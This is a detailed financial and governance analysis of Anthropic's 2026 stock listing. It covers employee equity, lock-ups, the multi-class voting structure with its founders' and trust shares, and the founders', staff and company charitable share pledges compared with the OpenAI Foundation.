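The average per employee is probably far above what a typical recent recruit has. Companies normally set an option's exercise price at the share's value on the day of the grant, so an average exercise price of $2.91 suggests that most of the options are old. Investors paid $30 a share for an early series of Anthropic stock, or $3 after adjusting for the ten-for-one split. Anthropic had just over 800 employees when it bought back staff shares in 2025, according to The Decoder. If, to take an extreme case, 800 people held all the options equally, each would have gained about $178 million at the offer price. The unvested RSUs, divided equally among 5,300 people, would come to $16 million each.

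According to the prospectus, as reported by MarketWatch, directors, officers, and current and former employees and consultants, not counting the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. They must therefore have already owned at least about that many, but this may have been only part of their holdings. The last row below assumes, purely for illustration, that it was a fifth.

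| What counts as the staff's | Shares | Of 16.2 billion | Of 18.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options and RSUs | 2.83 billion | 17% | 15% |
| Options, RSUs and 315 million shares | 3.14 billion | 19% | 17% |
| Options, RSUs and 1.58 billion shares | 4.40 billion | 27% | 24% |

All three rows leave out the founders' 20 million listed options and RSUs. They assume that staff eventually earn every award, and they count each option as a whole share. They also count the few directors and consultants as staff, and the total would include any shares that belong to Mann.

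The evidence best supports a staff stake in Anthropic of 15 to 19 percent, fully diluted. The true figure could well be higher, since early employees have had five years to collect shares, but it would be lower if staff left before vesting. OpenAI's staff held about 16 percent in October 2025, and a further 10 percent was set aside for staff awards. The two companies may therefore have given their staff similar stakes, though OpenAI's 16 percent was vested equity and Anthropic's range includes about 1 billion units that staff have yet to earn.

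Even at the low end, employees have a claim on 2.83 billion Anthropic shares (first row), 1.7 times the founders' total. The question of whether the prospect of wealth influences the company's decisions therefore applies to the early staff as well as the seven people in the ownership table.

### Selling before the listing

Before November 2026, Anthropic's staff could sell their shares only when the company arranged it. In the 2025 buyback, current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. Anthropic bought the stock at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and The Decoder expected the buyback to total several hundred million dollars.

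The tender offer of February 2026 was about ten times larger. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, outside investors would buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock at a $350 billion valuation from current and former employees with at least a year's service. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion, including the new money they were putting in. The $350 billion valuation probably excluded that money, in which case staff got about the same price per share as the investors.

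Many employees seem to have kept their shares. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO* attributes this to confidence in the company and the prospect of a listing. Whalesbook is a weak source, and taxes or personal plans could also explain why people didn't sell. Those who waited benefited from a rise in the share price. If Anthropic had 14 billion to 16.4 billion fully diluted shares in February, the tender price was $21 to $25, adjusted for the later split, and the same shares sold for $83 nine months later.

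### Selling in the listing and after it

In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* cited people familiar with the plans, who said Anthropic was considering letting existing shareholders sell some of their stock in the listing itself and restricting later sales for longer than usual. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* added that the company might require ordinary employees to sell through preset trading plans. Employees with such plans set the dates or prices of future sales in advance, which makes it harder to trade on inside knowledge, such as details of an unreleased model.

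Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, 2 percent of the 1.127 billion on sale, for just under $2 billion. The October prospectus listed all seven founders as sellers but left the amounts blank. Even if the founders had been the only sellers, they would have sold only 1.4 percent of their combined stock, for about $280 million each.

Most of the remaining shares are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing. It stops insiders from all selling at once and pushing the price down. Anthropic's lock-up and related restrictions cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that could come from options, RSUs and convertible notes. MarketWatch gives these release dates:

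| Date | Shares released | Whose shares |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | up to 315 million | Staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million | Class A and Class N holders |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Class A and Class N holders |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | Not specified |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | Not specified |
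| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | Not specified |

Further releases follow roughly every two weeks after each set of results, until holders can sell all their shares. By early February about 2.75 billion shares will be able to trade, up from 1.13 billion. MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer expects this supply to hold down the price. He may be right in the long run, but the shares rose by more than a third in the two weeks after he wrote this. Investors also knew the release dates in advance, so the price may already reflect the extra supply.

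Staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. At the offer price, these were worth $26 billion, more than four times the February tender offer and nearly four times the $6.6 billion that OpenAI's staff sold in October 2025. Nobody outside the company knows how much Anthropic's staff sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but the total doesn't show how many came from staff.

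The listing also gave staff some independence from their employer. OpenAI could once threaten to exclude its critics from future tender offers. After Anthropic's lock-up ends, current and former employees can sell their vested shares on Nasdaq without an invitation from the company, subject to insider-trading rules. Unvested awards still give employees a reason to stay. At the early December price, the 1.03 billion RSUs were worth about $123 billion, or $23 million for each of the 5,300 employees if divided equally.

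## How Anthropic separated votes from ownership

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about an eighth of its outstanding shares, but together they can win any general shareholder vote. Their ordinary stock would not give them this control, because it makes up only about 22 percent of the voting shares and each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. In September 2026 Anthropic therefore asked shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has a similar class for its three founders.

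### The five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic describes in the prospectus as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and investment funds | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
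| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, such as whether to sell the company. It also elects the directors the trust doesn't choose.

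The public can buy only Class A stock in the listing. Class N stock has the same economic value and generally converts to Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon can't vote its Class N shares, but an unaffiliated buyer generally could. If Amazon sold all 1.93 billion of its shares this way, the number of Class A shares would rise from about 7.73 billion to 9.66 billion. If a fund owned 1 percent of Class A before the sale, its share of the general vote would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 percent, while the founders' share would stay at 50.1 percent.

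The single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent of the vote because its number of votes adjusts to the number of Class A shares. With 7.73 billion Class A votes, it carries about 7.76 billion. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 8.77 billion. Musk's super-voting shares in SpaceX have a fixed ten votes each, so new stock gradually reduces their share of the vote.

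The founders' Class A shares add to this majority. If all seven founders vote together, they have roughly 61 percent of the general vote, made up of the 50.1 percent from Class F and about 22 percent of the remaining 49.9 percent.

The Class T share has no part in the general vote, so the trust's power can't be added to the founders' percentage, as Popular AI (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

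### How a board election works

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to Zinner, the general vote fills three of them and the trust fills four.

For the three general seats, the founders first decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can therefore control it. If four founders support one candidate, while the other three and every outside shareholder support another, the four founders' candidate gets 50.1 percent of the vote from Class F and about 6 percent from their own Class A shares, and wins by 56 to 44.

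The trustees choose the other four directors and can remove them. Neither the founders nor the public can vote on these directors. Together, the trust and the founders' company can therefore fill the whole board.

Each director normally has one vote at board meetings, so the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. They could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, since boards normally hire and fire chief executives. The founders' 50.1 percent doesn't protect Amodei's position the way Musk's votes protect his at SpaceX.

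A merger or a change to the company's charter normally needs both the board's approval and a majority of the shareholder votes, so the founders and the trust's directors can each block the other.

The trust's majority is also fragile, because losing one seat is enough to remove it. This had already happened before the listing. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood on 7 October:

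| Seats | Who chose the directors | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |

The fourth trust seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei, the chief executive. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so on most questions Amodei could win with the support of the other two directors not chosen by the trust. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a three-to-three vote would not have removed him because dismissal required a majority.

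The trust also needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats, according to Zinner. Without that approval, the trust would have only three directors, the same number as the general vote elects, so it has a majority of the board only if it fills all four seats.

### How the trustees are chosen

The trust has five places for trustees, and four people filled them in late October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names them:

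- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Shareholders take no part in these appointments, so trustees who agree with each other can keep choosing like-minded successors.

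Trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested", meaning they shouldn't gain or lose money when Anthropic's value changes. They are also separate from the directors they appoint, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors sit on the board of the company they oversee.

Popular AI notes that the trust has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a new model was dangerous could not order Anthropic to withhold it. The trustee would have to persuade the directors, or persuade enough other trustees to replace those directors. Even directors chosen by the trust can't simply ignore profit, because a public benefit corporation still has duties to its shareholders.

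Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This gave the trust time to act through its directors.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds partly support this. Anthropic's prospectus puts AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but the four are best known for work in global health, national security, economics and physics. They could still judge safety questions well with good advice, but they would depend more on what Anthropic's own staff told them.

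loops criticises the secrecy around the trust. In early October Anthropic had published neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a separate voting agreement that the trust seems to have signed. loops thinks the voting agreement might restrict which directors the trust can appoint. The trustees' independence is hard to judge without knowing what they have promised to do.

### What the staff's votes are for

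In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described Class E as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI's summary of the October filing says employees vote on "specified protections". Employees don't use Class E to elect directors in the general vote, though they can vote any Class A shares they own.

Class E stock may matter most as a way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees do this together. This power seems to be new, at least in the charter. In the earlier version, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the trust, and converting its Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. However, loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

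Requiring the staff's support protects the trust from the founders. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could not reverse the decision with their 50.1 percent alone. They would also need the support of employees, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety.

But employees also held options and restricted stock units worth about $232 billion at the offer price. If the trust's directors held back a profitable model for a year and the share price fell by 20 percent, those awards would lose about $47 billion in value, or nearly $9 million for each of the 5,300 employees if divided equally. The people who could overrule the trustees would then also have the strongest financial reason to do so.

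The strength of this check depends on what share of staff votes the founders need, and on whether senior employees have more Class E votes than new recruits. The founders might easily win a bare majority after a sharp fall in the share price. An 85 percent requirement, for example, would let a fairly small group of employees protect the trust.

OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 without a formal vote, by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, whatever the rules for Class E. A formal vote might still be better for the company, because employees could oppose the trust without resigning. If the ballot were secret, they could also support the trust without their colleagues knowing. OpenAI staff who were asked to sign a public letter could not support their board that way.

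### When founders disagree, give away shares or leave

If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders in effect decide the matter. For example, if 70 percent of Class A votes supported a proposal, 70 percent of the Class F votes would too.

The seven founders can't split evenly on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains. An even split becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because the other six can divide three against three. Three founders who expected outside shareholders to agree with them would then have little reason to compromise.

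The founders can also keep control after giving away nearly all their shares. According to Lichtenberg, a founder who gives away 98 percent still has a say in the Class F vote. The Class F share disappears only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

The table shows how far votes and ownership could separate if the founders always vote together, the total number of shares stays the same, and the recipients of their gifts vote independently.

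| Situation | Founders' part of the shares outstanding | Their part of the general vote | Founders needed to control Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 12.5% | 61% | 4 of 7 |
| All seven have given away 80% | 2.5% | 52% | 4 of 7 |
| All seven have given away 98% | 0.25% | 50.3% | 4 of 7 |
| Three remain, each having given away 98% | 0.11% | 50.2% | 2 of 3 |
| Two remain, and 90 days have passed | 0.07% | 0.1% | Class F no longer exists |

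In the fourth row, two people who agreed could decide every general vote while together owning less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic. If a third founder then left, the remaining two would lose nearly all their voting power at once 90 days later.

The prospectus says the seven founders are "initially" the only members of their company, which seems to leave room for new members. But adding members would not keep the Class F share in existence, because that depends on how many of the original seven remain.

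After Class F disappears, holders of Class A stock would elect the three general directors and decide other general matters. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares would still carry no general vote. The trust would keep its right to elect four directors, since its Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This is plausible because the trust could appoint most of the board, while the other votes would probably be spread among thousands of shareholders.

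### Arguments for the design

Class F lets the founders give away their wealth without losing control. If they had only Class A shares, giving away 80 percent of them would cut their combined vote from about 22 percent to 4 percent. A founder who believed Anthropic needed the founders' guidance would then have a good reason to delay giving.

The founders would also keep control if Anthropic sold much more stock. This could matter soon, because the company has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. If it raised another $200 billion by selling Class A shares at the offer price, the founders' share of Class A would fall from about 22 to 16 percent. Without Class F, each large stock sale to pay for computing could weaken their ability to resist investors who wanted faster profits.

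Anthropic justifies giving this power to these seven people by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have at least worked together for years, and none of them can control the company alone, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg can each control their companies. But the founders' shared history may make them slow to oppose one another, and Anthropic's confidence in its own founders is weak evidence that outsiders should trust them.

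Anthropic's trustees don't lose money if the company delays a model, so they can judge a delay more impartially than a founder with $20 billion in stock. The directors they appoint can own Anthropic shares, so this applies less to them.

### Arguments against it

Public shareholders can't win a general vote unless enough founders agree with them or the founders are deadlocked. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect a result "regardless of how they vote". If another company offered to buy Anthropic for 30 percent more than the market price, four founders could refuse even if every outside shareholder voted to accept. The outside shareholders could still sell their shares on Nasdaq, but they wouldn't get the extra 30 percent.

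Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is eligible for the same exemption from the rules on executive pay committees that SpaceX planned to use.

Investors knew all this when they paid $83 a share, and by early December the price was about 44 percent higher. This suggests that the voting rules didn't deter many buyers, but two weeks of trading can't show whether the rules will harm those buyers later.

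The founders could also keep their votes long after giving up most of their financial interest. If all seven gave away 98 percent of their shares, a mistake that damaged Anthropic's value would cost them a fiftieth of what it would today, and other shareholders would bear almost all of the loss. However, each founder's remaining shares would still be worth about $400 million at the offer price, so they would still have reason to care about the share price. A smaller stake would also weaken their financial reason to release a dangerous model. The gifts should therefore worry shareholders who mainly want their money managed carefully more than people who mainly fear reckless AI development.

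Another objection is that people who guard a company's mission and can't easily be removed may harm the company. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who said the board members "could do whatever they wanted", however much they damaged Unilever. Several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds.

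Anthropic's shareholders can't remove its trustees either. The trustees have more power than the Ben & Jerry's board because they choose most of the parent company's own directors. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff can overrule them. That would partly answer the objection that the trustees are beyond challenge. It would also weaken the case for trustees with no money at stake, because people with billions of dollars at stake could reverse their decisions.

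### What Ritter's figures show

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, compiles data on companies that list with more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. The proportion among all newly listed companies that year was 41 percent, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Unequal voting rights have become common, but a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote is still unusual.

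Ritter also compared the returns of technology companies that listed from 1980 onwards. In their first three years after listing, companies with several classes of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

These figures are evidence against the claim that unequal votes usually ruin investors. People who bought these technology stocks did well on average, even though founders or other insiders could often outvote them.

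Unequal votes may not have caused the higher returns. Founders of promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are eager to buy, while founders of weaker companies may have to accept one vote per share. The promising companies would probably have done better under either system. A few huge successes can also raise the average. If nine companies out of ten matched the comparable stocks and the tenth beat them by 190 points, the average advantage would be 19 points.

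Three years is also a short period for judging control that may last for decades. Founders usually know their company well and own much of it when it goes public. The risks are greater 20 years later, when they may have sold or given away most of their stock, lost interest or misjudged a new technology. Anthropic's rules allow a particularly wide gap between votes and ownership, so the early results of companies whose founders still owned large stakes are a poor guide to its later years.

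Share returns are even weaker evidence of whether Anthropic will benefit the public. If Anthropic withheld a profitable model because it could help people make biological weapons, its shares might fall even though it had done what its founders promised. They might rise if it released the model and other people suffered the harm.

How the founders and trustees use their powers would be much better evidence. Listed American companies must publish the results of shareholder votes, which will help outsiders assess the founders. Because Class F normally votes as a block of known size, outsiders should be able to subtract it from the total to see how the Class A holders voted, and so tell when the founders overruled other shareholders and on which issues. The trustees' choices will be harder to assess, because outsiders can see whom they appoint to the board but not which decisions those directors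 prevented.

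## Shares promised to charity and the public, and how binding the promises are

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give 80 percent of their shares to good causes. The company has also promised some of its own stock, partly to match staff donations and partly through a new fund. A charity is already one of OpenAI's largest owners, and Altman has discussed giving another 5 percent of the company to the American public. At 2026 prices, the Anthropic promises and the OpenAI charity's shares are together worth more than $400 billion. Very little of this has reached anyone yet, and some of the promises would be much easier to break than others.

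The table values Anthropic's shares at the offer price of $83.

| Promise | Size | Legal force | Who decides on spending | Paid out so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of their shares, $112 billion | None; the founders can withdraw them | Each founder | Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares in charitable accounts |
| Anthropic staff pledges and match | Perhaps $66 billion | A written plan; final once a charity owns the shares | The staff who pledge | No total published |
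| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a company it owns | Anthropic's board, for now | Nothing reported |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | A charity owns the shares and must use them for its mission | The Foundation's board | $41 million in 2025, several hundred million dollars since |
| Altman's proposal | 5% of OpenAI, about $43 billion | None; the talks are at an early stage | Probably Congress | Nothing |
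| Sanders's proposal | Half the shares of large AI companies | A bill in Congress | The government | Nothing |

### The founders' pledges

Anthropic dates the founders' pledges to 2021, when they started the company. Dario Amodei described the pledges in an essay in January 2026, and the prospectus repeated them in October. The prospectus also calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They could give through ordinary charities, their own foundations or donor-advised funds (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

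Eighty percent of the founders' 1.69 billion shares is about 1.35 billion. Sataua valued these at $79 billion in October, using the last private price. Less than a month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, or $16 billion per founder.

A founder who gave nothing away would break no contract. Investors would have little reason to complain, because the prospectus warned them that the pledges might lapse. The main safeguard is the founders' reputations. Seven of them have publicly made the same promise, and anyone who backed out would look bad compared with the other six.

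Some of Anthropic's founders were interested in charity long before they had money to give. Jared Kaplan recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and spending the ride discussing which charities could do the most good (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the founders see philanthropy as part of how the company should be run.

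Actual gifts are better evidence than pledges. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds. They were worth about $380 million at the offer price, which is only about 2 percent of what his pledge requires. He probably still controls the votes attached to them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that he votes the Anthropic shares of two charities, which are probably the ones that run these funds.

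The pledge covers the founders' "personal equity", and it is unclear whether this includes shares in trusts for their families. If it doesn't, the pledge covers fewer than 1.35 billion shares.

### Matching the staff's donations

Anthropic also adds its own stock when employees pledge theirs to charity. About half of the staff take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

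Anthropic gives three shares to charity for each share that a longer-serving employee pledges, but only one for each share that a newer recruit pledges. A pledge of 1,000 shares should eventually bring charities 4,000 shares if an early employee makes it and 2,000 if a recent recruit does. The match has become less generous, but the early staff who get the better terms probably own most of the valuable stock.

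Anthropic employees' promises are firmer than the founders'. The company filed the plan documents with its prospectus, so the terms are on record. An employee who has moved shares into a donor-advised fund can't take them back. It is less clear what happens to stock that an employee has pledged but not yet transferred, for example because it hasn't vested.

Unlike the founders' pledges, which cost only the founders, the match costs every Anthropic shareholder. The company pays in stock, which uses no cash but dilutes the other owners. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the match as a cost that prospective investors saw in the company's figures before the listing. Anthropic recorded $541 million of expenses for the match in 2025, about 4 percent of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

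### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to the prospectus, published eight days later, the company had contributed 846,840,960 shares of its non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic had announced the contribution as "subject to stockholder approval", but Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the prospectus.

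The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI has affected.

This flexibility leaves outsiders with fewer safeguards. An American charity has to use its property for charitable purposes and publish a yearly tax return, while an LLC doesn't have to do either. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what the fund pays out. The prospectus says the shares may be "transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold". Anthropic promised in its announcement not to use them for lobbying or political donations, but according to Token Runner, the prospectus doesn't repeat this promise.

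Anthropic's accounts don't count the fund's shares as outstanding while an Anthropic subsidiary holds them. This is reasonable, because stock that a company holds in itself has no value to outsiders until the company transfers it. Other shareholders will be diluted when the fund gives away or sells the shares, and charities will gain nothing before then.

The board may also add up to 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50 percent above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. A brief rise isn't enough, because the shares must have closed above the new milestone on 90 or more of the 120 most recent trading days. Their average price over the ten days before Anthropic issues the new shares must be above it too.

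The next table assumes the board always adds the full 2 percent and Anthropic issues no other shares. It starts from 18.4 billion fully diluted shares, including the stock sold in November.

| Milestone | Most shares the fund could hold | Percentage of the company | Value at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | 0.85 billion | 4.6% | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | 1.21 billion | 6.5% | $151 billion |
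| $186.75 | 1.59 billion | 8.3% | $297 billion |
| $280.13 | 1.97 billion | 10.1% | $553 billion |

The price in early December was within about 4 percent of the first milestone, but it would have to stay above $124.50 for more than four months of trading. Even then, the board could decide to add nothing.

The OpenAI Foundation's warrant gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold, whereas nobody can force Anthropic's board to add any shares to its plan. Anthropic compares that plan with the growing stock awards that technology companies often give executives, and says it is directing "that equity to the public benefit". SpaceX, for example, has given Musk awards that also grow with the company's value.

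### Does it add up to 20 percent?

Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff programme together dedicate "roughly 20%" of its shares to the public good, but it has not published a breakdown. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their 10 percent stake, which adds 8. That leaves about 7 points, or 1.2 billion shares, for the staff's pledges and the company's match.

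The best available estimate falls short of that. As Canelakes reports, TechCrunch put the staff's pledges at about $23 billion and the match at $53 billion, at $95 a share. Dividing by the price gives the number of shares:

| Part of the claim | Shares | Percentage of 16.9 billion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | Prospectus |
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | 8.0% | Holdings in the prospectus |
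| Staff pledges | 242 million | 1.4% | TechCrunch's estimate |
| Anthropic's match | 558 million | 3.3% | TechCrunch's estimate |
| Total | 3.00 billion | 17.7% | |

Rounding 17.7% to "roughly 20%" is generous, but the estimate could easily be too low. Its match averages 2.3 shares for every share pledged. At that ratio, the staff would have to pledge about 360 million shares to supply the full 7 percentage points. That is about one in nine of the 3.14 billion shares made up of their options, their restricted stock units and the shares they could sell on the first day of trading. If the half of the staff who take part own half of this stock, they would have pledged a little under a quarter of their holdings on average. That is plausible for a company whose early staff included many people interested in giving. Benjamin Mann, an early employee who isn't among the seven founders in the prospectus,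 might also have pledged a large number of shares.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker. Longterm Wiki estimates that employees had already committed $20 billion to $40 billion of stock, or 6 to 11 percent of Anthropic at the $350 billion valuation the wiki seems to use. The missing 7 points fall within that range, but the range is wide, and it's unclear whether it includes the match. The $541 million expense for 2025 looks far too small, since it would be only 0.9 percent of the company even at the $61.5 billion valuation Anthropic used for its share buyback that year. But it covers a single year, and the accounts may not yet include matches on stock that staff have still to earn.

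The total is therefore probably between 17 and 20 percent of the shares Anthropic counted in June. The November share sales diluted this stake, so if the October claim was exactly right, it is now about 18 percent of the company.

The word "dedicated" is harder to defend than the number, because the founders can withdraw their 8 percentage points and a company that Anthropic owns holds the fund's 5. Only the staff programme puts shares where neither Anthropic nor the donor can take them back, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many shares it has moved there.

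Shareholders who promised nothing also bear some of the cost. The fund and the match account for about 8 of the 17.7 points, and all shareholders bear that part in proportion to their stakes. Amazon, for example, indirectly pays for more of the fund than all seven founders combined.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger legal claim to its shares because it already owns them and must use them for its charitable purpose. Its 2025 tax return valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its share rights at $26.8 billion. The return also lists about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

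That is $1 in grants for every $4,000 of assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation received its shares only at the end of October and could not have sold much of a private company's stock and spent the proceeds in two months.

Its later spending is a better test. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported on 4 December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The approved sum is more than 20 times the total for 2025, but only 0.6 percent of the year-end assets. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the Foundation would start by committing $25 billion to health and protection against AI risks. At $1 billion every eight months, the Foundation would take nearly 17 years to approve that much in grants.

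American law requires private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, to spend about 5 percent of their investments each year. The rule doesn't appear to apply to the Foundation, which files Form 990 rather than the return private foundations file. If it did apply, 5 percent of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year.

Spending $8 billion a year would also be difficult before OpenAI lists its shares. OpenAI's August 2026 purchase of shares from current and former staff totaled about $7 billion. The Foundation could sell stock privately to investors without weakening its control, or borrow against it. But if OpenAI keeps growing, selling early would mean missing later gains. If the Foundation had sold $10 billion of stock at the October 2025 price, it would have missed nearly $4 billion in gains by the following February.

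Waiting makes less sense if the money is meant to prepare people for powerful AI. Money to protect hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, does more good if it is spent before the attacks. OpenAI argued that the restructuring gave the charity resources before AGI arrives.

### Waiting for the shares to become money

Anthropic's donors face delays too, because most staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Their lock-up lasts up to 180 days and may end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November, or until after the third-quarter results, though they can release some shares after about 180 days. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable.

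A gift to a donor-advised fund may not reach a working charity for years, because the law doesn't require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year. The donor still gets the tax benefit on the day of the transfer.

The cash Anthropic has paid or promised is small by comparison. It includes $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, of which the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and two other local causes. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing the effects of AI on jobs, and $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI. Fortune reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get a $10,000 grant and free credits to use Claude. This may benefit Anthropic as well as the charities, some of which will presumably become paying customers.

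The estimated value of the promises rises and falls with the stock. The middle column below scales TechCrunch's $156 billion estimate for the fund, the staff pledges and the match.

| Anthropic share price | Fund, staff pledges and match | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low in the week of 23 November) | $121 billion | $100 billion |
| $83.00 (offer price) | $136 billion | $112 billion |
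| $95.00 (early on the first day of trading) | $156 billion | $128 billion |
| $119.68 (early December) | $197 billion | $162 billion |

The promised shares gained $138 billion in value in under two weeks, and they could lose as much just as quickly. A charity that hired staff based on the December figure would be taking a serious risk. Pollard found that nonprofits were preparing to grow but not counting on immediate money.

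He also cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so this would be a 6 percent increase. The estimate assumes that donors give what they intend to and the valuations last.

Owning a company's stock can also influence what a charity does, because its funds depend on the share price. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of Anthropic stock and is considering a grant to a group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI. If the group succeeds and the share price falls 10 percent, the foundation loses $100 million that it could have spent on other causes. The OpenAI Foundation has this problem on a much larger scale. If its safety committee stopped the release of a model and OpenAI's value fell 10 percent, the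 Foundation would lose about $18 billion. Once Anthropic's donors are free to sell, they can largely solve the problem by having their charities exchange the stock for other investments, but the OpenAI Foundation can't do that quickly.

### Taxes and the real cost of a gift

American tax law makes it cheaper to give away shares that have risen in value than to sell them and give the cash. The donor avoids tax on the gain and can usually deduct the shares' value from taxable income.

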